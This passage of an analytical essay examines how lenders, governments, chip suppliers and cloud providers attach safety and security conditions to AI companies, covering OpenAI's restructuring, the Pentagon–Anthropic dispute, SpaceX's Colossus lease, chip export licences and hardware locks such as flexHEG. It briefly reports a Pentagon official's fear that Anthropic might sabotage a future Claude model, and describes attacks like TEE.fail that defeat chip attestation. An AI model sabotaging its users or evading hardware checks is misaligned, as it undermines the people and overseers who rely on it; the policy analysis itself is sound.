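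Microsoft's leverage had weakened because OpenAI could get compute elsewhere, so the loss of exclusivity fits the inequality well. The removal of the AGI clause is harder to explain, since the clause protected OpenAI. But OpenAI needed it less by 2026. Once Microsoft's licence was non-exclusive and had a fixed end date, OpenAI could sell to anyone without first declaring AGI. Microsoft also gained, because an event with an uncertain date could no longer change its rights.

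The clause was meant to serve the public by keeping the most powerful systems under a non-profit's control. But no outsider could enforce it, so OpenAI and Microsoft could trade it away like any other commercial term, without considering that purpose. OpenAI had already given up most of the protection in October 2025, when it extended Microsoft's rights past AGI. Microsoft's financial terms lasted better. It still has its revenue share, and its stake in OpenAI was about 27 percent in October 2025.

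### Investors' deadline and the attorneys general

Other investors wanted OpenAI to change its legal form because its profit-making arm limited what they could earn and answered to the non-profit's board. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The rest was a tranche with a prior action attached, like Arven's first payment, except that SoftBank wanted fewer restrictions on the recipient.

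OpenAI could not complete the change if the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, or of California, where it is based, opposed it. Both supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop one from giving away its assets. SoftBank's deadline strengthened their position, because every month of delay brought OpenAI closer to losing $20 billion. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control.

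In October 2025 both attorneys general let a revised plan proceed in return for written commitments. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. Its safety and security committee can order the company to halt a model's release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also agreed to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

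These are stronger safety terms than any donor or investor had obtained from OpenAI, and they don't depend on money. SoftBank finished paying in December 2025, so its condition no longer has any effect, but the attorneys general still supervise the foundation and can sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments. In the inequality, b from the approval has fallen to zero, and the threat of a lawsuit provides r, the cost a third party can impose.

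Whether the terms will work in practice is less certain. Apart from Kolter, the two boards began with the same members, so the foundation directors who would have to stop a release also sit on the board of the company that wants it. Because the commitments are not a court order, an attorney general would have to sue before a judge could enforce them. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may be less interested in enforcing the commitments.

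### The ethics board that DeepMind asked for

Sellers can set conditions too, but they face an extreme form of the obsolescing bargain. When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board to oversee Google's use of their technology and a ban on military uses. Facebook's interest in buying the company gave them bargaining power, and Google agreed to both conditions.

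DeepMind's ethics board reportedly met once, in 2015, and Google never published its membership. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make DeepMind more independent, until Google ended the talks in 2021. After the sale, Google owned the company, the technology and the computers. The founders could still threaten to resign, and the threat had some force because Google wanted their skills, but resigning would also have ended their influence.

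The ban on military use survived for a while in another form. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The employees had more power over Google than DeepMind had under its contract, because Google needed their work every day. Google removed both exclusions from its principles in February 2025.

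Founders who wanted a firmer promise would have had to keep a legal right when they sold, such as a class of shares with a veto over military contracts or an option to buy the company back. Google might have paid less, or refused. The price of a condition is easier to see at the sale than later, because the buyer has to say what it would pay without it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The sharpest dispute over an AI company's terms also concerned military use and surveillance. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used its power as a customer to get a safety limit removed. Anthropic's policy for military users barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Each side was both provider and recipient, because the department wanted Anthropic's Claude models and Anthropic wanted the large market the department controlled.

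Most of the facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The military had used Claude since 2024, with the two limits in place throughout. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the models, so it had little chance of detecting a breach.

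That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national security requires, to get Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

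Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Anthropic about a draft contract, saying he thought the two sides were "very close".

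The Pentagon's main argument is about who decides how the military uses AI. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, and that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials phone the company for permission if they needed an exception. He also feared that the company might sabotage a future version of Claude. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more carefully that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

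Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with Americans' data. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to a particular operation and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted a veto, because a customer who can leave does not have to accept its supplier's limits. But switching suppliers takes months, which is too long for a commander who discovers a limit in the middle of a war.

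The government had used two different laws to make its designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Main reason | Government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | Restrictions on Claude could make it unreliable for the military |
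| Effect | Permanent order against the bans | Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' work for it |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a hearing, and exceeded a law aimed at adversaries who sabotage military systems. By then, government lawyers had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that Lin considered each of the three grounds sufficient on its own.

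The appeals court had signalled a different approach in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented; she thought the law did not apply to a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

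Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

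The legal position resembles the Medicaid decision in *NFIB v. Sebelius*, which let the federal government withhold new money from states but not the money they already had. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may refuse to buy Claude, but under her ruling it may not punish Anthropic by cutting it off from unrelated customers. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic estimated that the wider bans would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The Pentagon's leverage therefore came mainly from the threat to unrelated business, which Lin suspended with a temporary order within a month.

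Anthropic kept its limits, but the Pentagon now has much less reason to care about them. The Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, but Michael said on 20 November that it was not using the models for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two limits in Lin's account. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the February break, and Amodei dismissed the deal's safety arrangements as "safety theater" in an internal memo. If a competitor accepts weaker terms, one company's refusal mainly affects which company supplies the military and has less effect on what the military does.

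This dispute also adds a cost that the inequality from Arven's audit office left out, because third parties can punish a recipient for keeping a promise as well as for breaking one. Suppose an AI company promised a lender that it would never sell models for autonomous weapons. A government that penalised such limits would raise c, perhaps far above anything the lender could offer. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief supporting the rehearing, in which seventeen former officials similarly argued that no company can honour a safety commitment if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to blacklisting.

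### What a public rescue could demand

Governments would have far more leverage over an AI company that could not pay its debts. The possibility became a political issue in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might provide a "backstop" for the borrowing behind AI chips and data centres. She soon withdrew the word. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for the industry. OpenAI had by then committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on compute over eight years.

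In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in the growth of AI. A stake can pay the public well without giving it control. When the US government took almost 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A government that wanted safety terms would have to negotiate them separately.

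By late 2026 some critics argued that a rescue was already under way. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation or protection from competition. They argue that a bill the Senate approved in November to speed up data centre construction is a covert bailout. The bill would require utilities to get only "reasonable financial assurances" that they could recover the cost of new power lines from a data centre's owner. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer warn that the owner is often a shell company, so households might have to pay if it failed.

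The article is an opinion piece, and it defines a bailout broadly enough to include many ordinary industrial policies. But whatever one thinks of the bill, the distinction between loans and lighter rules matters for conditionality. The government can write a safety promise into a loan agreement, whereas a company that benefits from a lighter rule signs nothing and owes nothing in return. If support for AI companies comes mainly through permits and liability limits, governments may never get the chance to ask for safety terms.

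In an overt rescue, a government could require the company to let public testers examine each new model before release, report serious incidents within days, protect its models from theft, and give an independent body the power to delay a release. The government should ask for as much as possible before paying, because a threat to let the company collapse becomes less believable once it has the money, for the same reason that the IMF kept paying Argentina. The company could change its articles of association and admit the testers within days, so both could be prior actions, while a promise to build a good safety team would take years to check.

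Suppose that during a crisis the government guarantees $20 billion of a company's debt, which lowers its interest rate by two percentage points and saves it $400 million a year. In return, the company promises testing and delayed releases that cost it $250 million a year. With the values used for Arven's original credit line (δ = 0.9 and p = 0.8), the company keeps the promise as long as it costs no more than 0.72 × $400 million, or $288 million a year. After the crisis, investors regain confidence and offer loans at only half a point above the guaranteed rate. The guarantee is now worth $100 million a year, and the limit falls to $72 million, below the cost of the promise. The company can then refinance and leave the program, as large American banks did in 2009.

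The government could prevent this by securing a penalty that does not depend on the loan. Suppose the company also gives it a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price, which the government can use only if the testing stops. If the warrant survives repayment and using it would cost existing shareholders $4 billion, the limit returns to $288 million with no loan outstanding, because at this discount factor losing $4 billion once is as bad as losing $400 million every year. The Intel deal includes a similar warrant, which lets the government buy another 5 percent of Intel at a fixed price within five years, but only if Intel's stake in its chip-making business falls below 51 percent.

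A golden share, which carries special veto rights, would be more direct. In 2025 the US government demanded one in US Steel before it would let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the government veto plant closures and moving jobs abroad. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the government objected. Because the government had not lent US Steel money, the company could not end the veto by repaying a loan.

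General legislation, like France's ban on short flights, would bind a rescued company's rivals too. But it is slower to pass, and the company might lobby against it after it recovers. A rescue loan could require the company to support such a law, or at least not oppose it, though courts might reject that condition as a restriction on speech.

How all of these devices are used depends on who holds them. The government that rescued an AI company could be the same one that threatened in February 2026 to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. That government could use a loan, a warrant or a golden share to demand that the company remove its safety limits. A foundation or an independent regulator would be less likely to do so, but neither could afford the rescue.

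## Conditions attached to computing power and AI chips

An AI company that refinances a rescue loan escapes the loan's conditions, but it still needs computing power. Many AI companies rent theirs, so their suppliers keep leverage over them for as long as the lease runs. A company that sells chips outright loses most of its leverage once it delivers them, and governments that want to control chips have relied on export licences instead.

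### From a condition to a cut-off

To enforce a condition on compute, the provider sets a rule, finds out that the customer has broken it, decides to act, and cuts off service. The threat is only as strong as the loss the customer would suffer while looking for another supplier.

Microsoft does not allow customers to use its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 it announced that a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in Europe. Microsoft ordered a second review, and on 25 September it switched off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

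Microsoft needed journalists to find the breach. Its reviewers did not open the unit's files, which belonged to the customer, and relied on Microsoft's own records and messages. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings within days of the August report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. By the time Microsoft acted, the value of its service over the alternative (b in the inequality from Arven's audit office, c ≤ δpb) had probably fallen a lot.

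Other customers have had less time. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's warning before it stopped hosting the site, which then stayed offline for about five weeks. A leading AI developer would probably need longer to get back online, because it needs tens of thousands of scarce chips wired together, rather than the ordinary servers Parler used, and may have to adapt its software to a different kind of chip.

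### What a cloud provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that cloud companies help governments regulate AI by keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. Cloud companies already know who pays the bill, how many chips a customer uses and for how long. They can also measure how heavily the chips are used and how much data passes between them, which helps distinguish training a large model from running many small jobs.

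A computing provider can estimate the size of a training run from its billing records, without looking at the model. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 30,000 of them run at 40 percent of that speed, they reach 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that several AI rules use, in a little over three months.

A computing provider normally cannot see the customer's code, training data or finished model, because customers expect privacy and often encrypt their work. A provider could therefore enforce a limit on the size of a training run much more easily than a promise to test the model for dangerous abilities. However, a customer can get around a size limit by dividing its work among several providers, each of which sees only part of it.

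*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, owners can deny access to them, regulators can count chips, and very few companies make the most advanced ones. These features make it possible to cut off a customer, but the provider may not want to. A cloud company that does so loses revenue, and its other customers may worry that they will be next. If a breach harms only third parties, the provider has little commercial reason to look for it.

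Both papers were early proposals, and governments have adopted only parts of the idea. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models. California's legislature went further that year with SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers training large models and be able to shut down their work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold but puts its duties on developers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips remotely. The bill aims to keep chips from adversaries rather than to control what a customer's model might do.

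### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

SpaceX is the one prominent supplier to claim a safety condition on compute. In May 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built it to train its model Grok. Musk claimed in a reply on X that SpaceX could take the chips back if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity", but this claim was not in the press release (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

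The terms the two companies have disclosed do not include a harm clause. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the June 2026 version of the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes the price, the length of the agreements and each side's right to end them. The same passage presents the agreements as a way to earn money from spare capacity while keeping the option to take it back for SpaceX's own projects. SpaceX did not file the contracts, so they could still contain such a clause.

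The right to leave changed several times.

| Document | Monthly price | Earliest notice by either side |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, 20 May 2026 | $1.25 billion | No fixed period given |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | After three months |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October 2026 | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | After fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

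In every version, either side can end the agreement without a reason by giving 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) quotes the May wording, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the later versions. If one side gave notice as soon as it was allowed to, the agreements would end between April and June 2027.

A harm clause would therefore matter mainly if it let SpaceX act before those dates or in less than 90 days, which could be important if a model turned out to be dangerous. But "harm humanity" is at least as vague as a promise to develop AI safely, and the disclosed terms do not appoint anyone to judge it. In practice Musk would decide, because he was to hold about 82 percent of SpaceX's votes after the listing. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg, "It's less about the actual provision; it's more just about who's running the provision."

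Musk has given a different reason for the short lease. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he wrote on 28 May that SpaceX had asked for the short term, that it would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", and that it might need the compute back "if compute gets super tight". SpaceX's contract to supply Google has the same 90-day exit after the end of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. This suggests that the exit is an ordinary commercial term.

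A right to leave for any reason is a poor way to enforce a particular promise. Suppose Arven's bank still stops lending with probability 0.8 if the audit office closes, but now also stops with probability 0.5 if the office stays open, because it may want the money for something else. Call the second probability q. If the government closes the office once the bank has gone, the limit on the cost of the promise becomes

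c ≤ δ(p − q)b / (1 − δq)

With the figures for the original credit line, the limit falls from 7.2 to 4.9. The office costs 5, so the government closes it, because keeping the promise no longer protects its credit enough to be worth the cost. Similarly, if Anthropic expects to lose the Memphis chips whenever SpaceX wants them for Grok, it has less to gain from behaving as Musk would like.

SpaceX could hurt Anthropic by leaving. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $111.1 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $31.4 billion with Microsoft by 2033, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by CNA on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Spread evenly over the contracts, those minimums come to about $2.6 billion a month, less than the $3.1 billion that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX. The comparison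 is rough because payments probably rise over time, and Anthropic also leases chips through Broadcom. Anthropic's cash would not solve the problem at once. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but it told investors that the supply of compute would be the main limit on AI's growth.

It is less clear that SpaceX would want to leave. In June it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute was so scarce, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX had a reason to stress this, since it was arguing that it did not depend on the contracts and did not have to file them. In the third quarter, a single customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion.

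The shortage of chips strengthens SpaceX's threat because Anthropic would struggle to replace the capacity and SpaceX could easily lease it to someone else. A glut would weaken the threat on both counts. So a supplier's leverage over an AI company depends heavily on the chip market, much as the World Bank's leverage over Chad depended on the price of oil.

Neither side is reported to have given notice by mid-November. According to Infobae, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts suggested that the lease would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. A week later, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, he said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. Anthropic has not announced such an order.

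SpaceX could also use its exit right to obtain something other than safety. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could give notice during a shortage and then charge two or three times as much, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic e SpaceX*. It could as easily demand that Anthropic change a policy Musk dislikes. The law would probably not help Anthropic much, because SpaceX would only be threatening to end a contract in a way its terms allow, as the airline did in *Times Travel*.

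Anthropic's larger suppliers have less freedom. CNA reported that about 80 percent of the $518 billion in the draft prospectus was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases, worth about $161 billion, unless the other defaults. Anthropic must pay Microsoft under their contract unless Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not correct it.

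These terms mainly protect the suppliers' income but also affect their leverage. A supplier that has promised capacity until 2033 cannot threaten to withdraw it over a new safety demand unless the contract already allows that. Cloud companies often reserve the right to suspend customers who break their usage policies, so they could include a safety condition in those policies from the start. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its shareholders, distributors and competitors, so if one of them used a safety clause against Anthropic, customers might doubt its motives.

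### Chips for the Gulf and China

Governments have imposed conditions on a larger scale than suppliers have, mostly through American export licences. Some conditions are meant for safety (limiting harm from the AI itself), some for security (such as keeping chips away from China's military), and some for commercial gain. Official statements often mix the three.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, about two dozen countries such as China and Russia could buy none, and most of the rest faced national caps. Companies could get larger allowances by meeting standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer screening. American cloud companies that used this route had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The rule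 also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced models, which are the numbers that store what a model has learned.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The administration argued that the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries. The caps gave those countries a reason to look for other suppliers, and the United States did not want them to choose China's Huawei.

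Microsoft's 2024 deal with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, shows how a private provider can carry out a government's policy. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud and, under American pressure, to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The companies also signed an agreement on security and responsible AI that they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. Smith told Reuters that if G42 broke this agreement, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. This is unusually strong legal enforcement for a condition on AI, but the companies did not publish the agreement, and Microsoft would have to bring the case against a partner in which it owns a stake.

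Later licences went to G42 directly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. American officials also linked chips for the United Arab Emirates to matching Emirati investment in the United States, according to Bloomberg.

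Chips for China came with the most explicit commercial condition. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule also capped a seller's shipments to China at half the number of chips it sold to American customers. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and the buyers had to screen their own customers and rule out military use.

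| Measure | Safety terms | Security terms | Commercial terms | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, 2025 (withdrawn) | Almost none | Caps, secure data centres, controls on weights | Half of computing power stays in the US | Commerce Department |
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Responsible-AI commitments, unpublished | Removal of Chinese equipment | G42 uses Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft, through arbitration |
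| G42 and Humain licences, 2025 | None published | Security and reporting requirements | Emirati investment in the US | Commerce Department |
| H200 sales to China, 2026 | None | Testing, customer screening, no military use | 25 percent payment | Seller, US laboratory, Commerce Department |

The United States has used its control over chips almost entirely for security and commercial ends. Security terms suit chip controls better than AI safety terms do, because officials can count chips or inspect a data centre more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. Even so, checking has been weak, and American officials can inspect sites in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced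 chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000.

A licence also has the same weakness as Canada's reactor sale to India, because a chip keeps working after its owner breaks a promise. The seller can still withhold spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips. Withholding them matters more for AI than for a reactor, since a few years of progress can make a chip uncompetitive. The threat works only if the buyer has no other supplier, and China is trying hard to build its own supply. In January 2026, just as the United States opened the way for H200 sales, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told their agents not to let the chips in.

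Hosted models are easier to withdraw than chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. Nobody had to recover any hardware, but the shutdown also cut off customers whom the restrictions may never have been meant to affect.

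### Locks built into chips

A provider could keep some control after delivery if the chip itself enforced the rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a set of papers by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, describes one such design, known as flexHEG. It adds a second processor that monitors the AI chip and can block work that breaks a rule. Both sit inside a sealed enclosure meant to detect tampering and disable the device. The software is open source so that outsiders can check what it does.

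Suppose two rival AI companies each fear that the other will start a large training run. They agree that for a year, neither will train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations. Each company loads this rule into its own chips, with an end date that it cannot bring forward. Monitoring processors count the operations across the cluster and stop the run if it reaches the limit. Each chip can produce a digitally signed statement of the rule it is following, so the other company can verify that the rule is in force without seeing any code or data.

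For that year the inequality hardly matters, because a company cannot break its promise on those chips even if it wants to. Nobody has to decide whether to punish it, so the lock also avoids the leniency that weakened the World Bank and the IMF. Sachs argued that governments in debt may get something in return for a promise they cannot break. Companies might accept such a lock voluntarily for the same reason, since it may bring them the other company's restraint. A fixed end date should also make the lock easier to accept than a permanent switch controlled by a supplier or a foreign state.

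The lock works only if the chips' owner cannot break it. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with protected processors by reading the traffic between processor and memory. With such keys, an owner could forge the signed statements. Commercial locks have failed in simpler ways. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released software that removed the limit. By 2022 a mining company had found a way around the limit on later cards. A sealed enclosure is supposed to prevent attacks like TEE.fail, but governments with large budgets could try much harder to break it than academics or miners.

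Owners can also avoid the lock by using other chips. Millions of advanced chips without it are already in use, and a company could train on those, on smuggled chips or on Chinese ones. In the example, each company would need to know how many chips the other owned, which requires records of sales or inspections of data centres. The rule might also be wrong. Counting operations is fairly easy, but a chip cannot detect harm to humanity, and a developer may find a way to build a more dangerous model with fewer operations. When the year ends, the agreement lapses unless both companies want to renew it.

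Petrie and colleagues describe a design that only partly exists. Recent Nvidia chips can already prove their identity and the state of their software to a remote computer. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could help locate a chip. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within about 200 kilometres.

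American lawmakers have concentrated on this simpler device, location verification. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both the Senate and the House in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. This would help catch smugglers, but it would not enforce any rule about how owners use the chips. The proposal still alarmed China. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, contained a back door. Nvidia denied it and argued against building remote shut-off switches into any chips, because hackers could use them too. A buyer that suspects a hidden switch has one more reason to move to domestic chips, so even a rumour of one can reduce the provider's leverage.

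### How much safety compute can buy

The argument for using compute to enforce safety promises rests on AI companies' continuing need for more of it. Chad could repay the World Bank out of its oil income, and American banks could leave their rescue programme once investors returned, but a leading AI developer that succeeds usually wants more chips the next year. Anthropic's commitments, substantially all of them for computing and infrastructure, had reached about $900 billion by November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

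With that much at stake, a supplier might be able to enforce a commitment even if it is unlikely to act. Suppose losing a supplier would cost a company $12 billion a year in profit, and the safety testing it has promised costs $500 million. At Arven's discount factor of 0.9, the company does better by testing if there is even a 5 percent chance that the supplier would cut it off. The supplier would not need a court, and it could act within days if its contract allowed it.

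The threat of a cut-off looks less effective for promises that constrain a company. Holding back a model while rivals release theirs might cost $6 billion a year, and the chance of a cut-off would then have to be about 56 percent to make keeping the promise worthwhile. Few suppliers would follow through that reliably against one of their largest customers. A company can also reduce its exposure in advance. Anthropic is moving from renting cloud services towards leasing chips directly and placing them in dedicated data centres.

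There is also little sign that suppliers want to enforce safety terms. Microsoft made OpenAI buy its compute exclusively from Azure, and SpaceX secured the right to take its chips back for Grok, but both were protecting their own businesses. A cloud company that added strict safety terms on its own would risk losing customers to a competitor, as Anthropic lost the Pentagon's work to OpenAI. Suppliers could avoid this by adopting common rules, as nuclear exporters did after India's test, but competition law might prevent this without a government's approval.

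The more serious objection is that a supplier or government could use control over compute to make other demands. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the power to cut off the company's compute would have provided more leverage than the loss of a $200 million contract. A president could ask cloud companies to stop serving a developer until it dropped its limits on autonomous weapons, and a supplier that also builds AI models could use a safety complaint to slow down a competitor. Sastry and colleagues warned that control over compute could concentrate power, and recommended safeguards against its abuse.

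For these reasons, compute is probably better for enforcing someone else's rule than for getting a promise. An independent regulator could define the test, hear the company's side, and order suppliers to suspend service if a model failed. The supplier would not have to judge the model or choose whether to act, which would solve the detection problem and make leniency harder. SB 1047 would have created part of such a system by requiring computing clusters to have a shutdown procedure.

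Enforcement through cloud companies would miss some of the largest developers. Google trains its models on chips it designs, in data centres it owns, so no outside cloud company could cut off its computing power. A regulator would have to rely on the few manufacturers of Google's chips, and they could only refuse to supply new ones.
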